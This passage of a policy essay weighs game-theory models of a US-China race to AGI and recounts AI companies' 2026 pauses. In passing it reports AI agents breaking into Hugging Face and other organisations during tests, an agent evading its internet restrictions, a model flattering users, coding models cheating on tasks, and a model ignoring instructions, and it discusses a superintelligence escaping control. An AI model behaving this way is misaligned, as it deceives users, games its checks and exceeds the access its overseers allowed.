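*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the chance of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Repeated play can help in Abraham's model but hurts in Root's, so dealing with each other for years does not guarantee restraint. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

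In both models, the way out is for each government to believe that the danger outweighs the prize and to know that the other believes it too. Abraham and colleagues think this knowledge would require ways to share information and verify promises.

### Why racing might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that people who want to race to superintelligence should, given their own beliefs, be frightened of a race. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman take these beliefs as premises and don't argue for them.

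A military advantage depends on how far behind other countries are. If AI improved gradually, they could keep up, so superintelligence would probably be decisive only if its abilities jumped suddenly. But developers would also be most likely to lose control during a jump, because control methods that worked on last month's system might fail on a far more capable one, and nobody would have time to develop new ones. If the US-led project lost control of a system that could defeat China's armed forces, that system could probably defeat America's too.

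The same beliefs give China a reason to attack the American project. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons it might not. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no race to win. Washington might hide its progress, though this would be very hard with a project that needed so many chips and so much electricity. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have none of the spare time for safety that advocates of racing promise.

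Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give the few people running it an enormous advantage over everyone else in their own country. If the United States won the race, that advantage could end the democracy it had raced to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, another name for the coordination game above. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is above 11 percent. In the RAND example with c = 3, the threshold was 67 percent. The games have the same structure, so the trust required depends on how bad a government thinks racing is.

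Their paper also shows how a government could share these fears and still build superintelligence. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance that its own system would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese system below 10 percent.

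The argument is convincing against a crash programme that aims for a sudden jump, but less so against a lead that grows over several years. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to notice such a lead and interfere, or to benefit as the technology spreads. But they accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Many American officials want such an advantage, and they can favour speed without believing that a single AI system will decide the whole contest.

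### Is the danger speed or uncertainty?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for faster development to shorten the uncertain period before AGI arrives. States that can't distinguish a defensive technology from an offensive one tend to assume the worst. She compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help governments once it arrives, for example by showing a president how Beijing would probably interpret a blockade.

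Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues against speed with evidence from the companies. They used to keep some finished models for many months before releasing them. By 2025, outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks to test a model. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely used coding models cheated on their tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

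Brundage doubts that shorter tests only mean companies have become better at testing. If they had, he argues, they would be fixing more of the known faults before release, and he doesn't see that happening. He also worries that hurried governments might use AI in ways that lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other too quickly for people to stop the escalation. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

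Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. Kreps puts it 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, going faster could shorten the wait only slightly. Progress in 2026 fits his timetable better than hers, although his prediction of superhuman ability in almost all of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025 was too early.

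Kreps asks for openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can see test results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, but a race gives both countries reasons to hide these things. Her argument depends mostly on openness, and the two governments could be more open without developing AI any faster.

A clear lead could reduce both dangers if the follower could see how large it was, because the leader would be in less of a hurry and the follower would have less to guess about. But the follower might also decide to sabotage the leader's project if it could see that it was behind.

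### What the companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why stopping is so hard. In their model, each company would prefer to stop second, after seeing that the other has stopped. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until there is a disaster. If each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both always continue until there is a disaster.

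A month later, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is close to Armstrong's model because it makes how careful Anthropic can be depend on how far ahead it is.

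The pauses later that year followed accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

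On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing other work in which its most capable models used tools. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in tests.

These pauses show that companies will accept some delay when their own systems alarm them. They are weak evidence that a lead over China improves safety, because the lead was not why the companies paused. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead.

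A lead over China doesn't remove the competitive pressure between American companies. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident. In Armstrong's model, D is the distance to the nearest competitor, which for a leading American company is usually another American company.

On 12 September, Amodei asked for a much longer delay, hoping to gain "an extra year or two". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between the companies on their pace, and then cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow down. Critics warned that government action might mainly protect the companies that were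 already ahead.

The present lead is too short to give the United States an extra year or two. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Americans can gain only as many months as their lead before China catches up. At half speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, during which the Americans would do seven months' work. Stopping completely would gain the same seven months. The limit may be a little longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down too. To gain a year or two, the United States would need either China's agreement or the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes tighter export controls would produce.

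American officials often give China as the reason not to slow down. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that China might continue if the United States paused, and that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In September 2026 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The people Zilan Qian interviewed in Washington couldn't name a lead that would be large enough. That may be the best evidence against the idea that a lead gives a country more time, since a government that never considers its lead large enough to allow a slowdown won't get any safety from it.

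### Is China racing?

The case for racing usually assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a country as racing if it makes its choices about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else.

By that definition, the Chinese government probably isn't racing. At a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025, Xi Jinping wanted the whole country's resources behind AI but told officials to concentrate on applications. Some Chinese companies come closer to the definition. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has called AGI the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI in September 2025 as a step towards superintelligence.

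It is hard to tell whether a government doesn't want to race or simply can't. If China badly wanted AGI but lacked the chips to build it, it would still promote cheap models and factory software, because it has enough chips for those. Beijing's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are better evidence of what it wants, because it could have let the chips in. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have done so. If Beijing began giving most of the country's best chips to one or two huge training runs, that would be a strong sign that it had started racing.

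Chinese officials tend to describe the American lead as an attempt to shut China out. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The complaint serves China's interests, because its companies want chips and foreign customers. But it also fits the government's long effort to stop depending on American technology, so officials probably believe much of it.

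*The Manhattan Trap* reports that Chinese military strategists have a narrower concern, "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the weaker nuclear power is safe as long as the stronger one remains vulnerable to it. An American lead in AI would threaten that stability if it seemed to end America's vulnerability, but a lead in office software wouldn't. In 2024 Amodei wrote of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese planner who read that would have reason to assume that an American lead would end that vulnerability.

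Some influential Chinese scientists share American fears of losing control of AI. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Tsinghua's Zhang Yaqin joined Western researchers in Beijing to call for a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. The Chinese scientists don't make policy, and signing a statement risks little, but they could argue for restraint in China if Washington offered it.

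If China isn't yet racing to build superintelligence, an American race to build it could prompt China to start. But it still wouldn't be safe for the Americans to stop for two years, because Chinese companies are only about seven months behind, and most of them would keep going whether or not their government cared about AGI.

### Would merging the laboratories help?

A single allied project would end the competition among the leading American companies, which are each other's closest rivals. In Armstrong's model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, going from five teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 67 percent to 42 percent at an enmity of 0.5. The merged project's nearest rival would be about seven months behind instead of a few weeks, so the project could spend months testing a model without losing first place.

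But if merging also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would go back up to 67 percent, and the merger would not have made the race any safer. This is quite possible. Google's managers would hate to lose to OpenAI, but they would not fear for their country's independence. The Pentagon might fear for it if China won, and Beijing would fear the same if the United States won. Beijing could also respond by combining its own laboratories, which would leave fewer competitors in the race, each with much more to lose.

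A merger would also remove some useful checks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Today a researcher who thinks one company is reckless can join another, which would be much harder with a single, secret project. Secrecy would also make it harder for China to tell whether the project had really paused.

If the aim is safety, it would be better to start with common rules for separate companies than with a merger. The companies could agree, for example, to give outside testers three months with every frontier model before release. Such an agreement might need an antitrust exemption, and the government would have to enforce it so that no company could gain by refusing. If Chinese companies carried on as before, the American lead in released models would fall from about seven months to four and stay there. A merger would make more sense if the companies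 kept breaking such rules, or if China had already built a single project.
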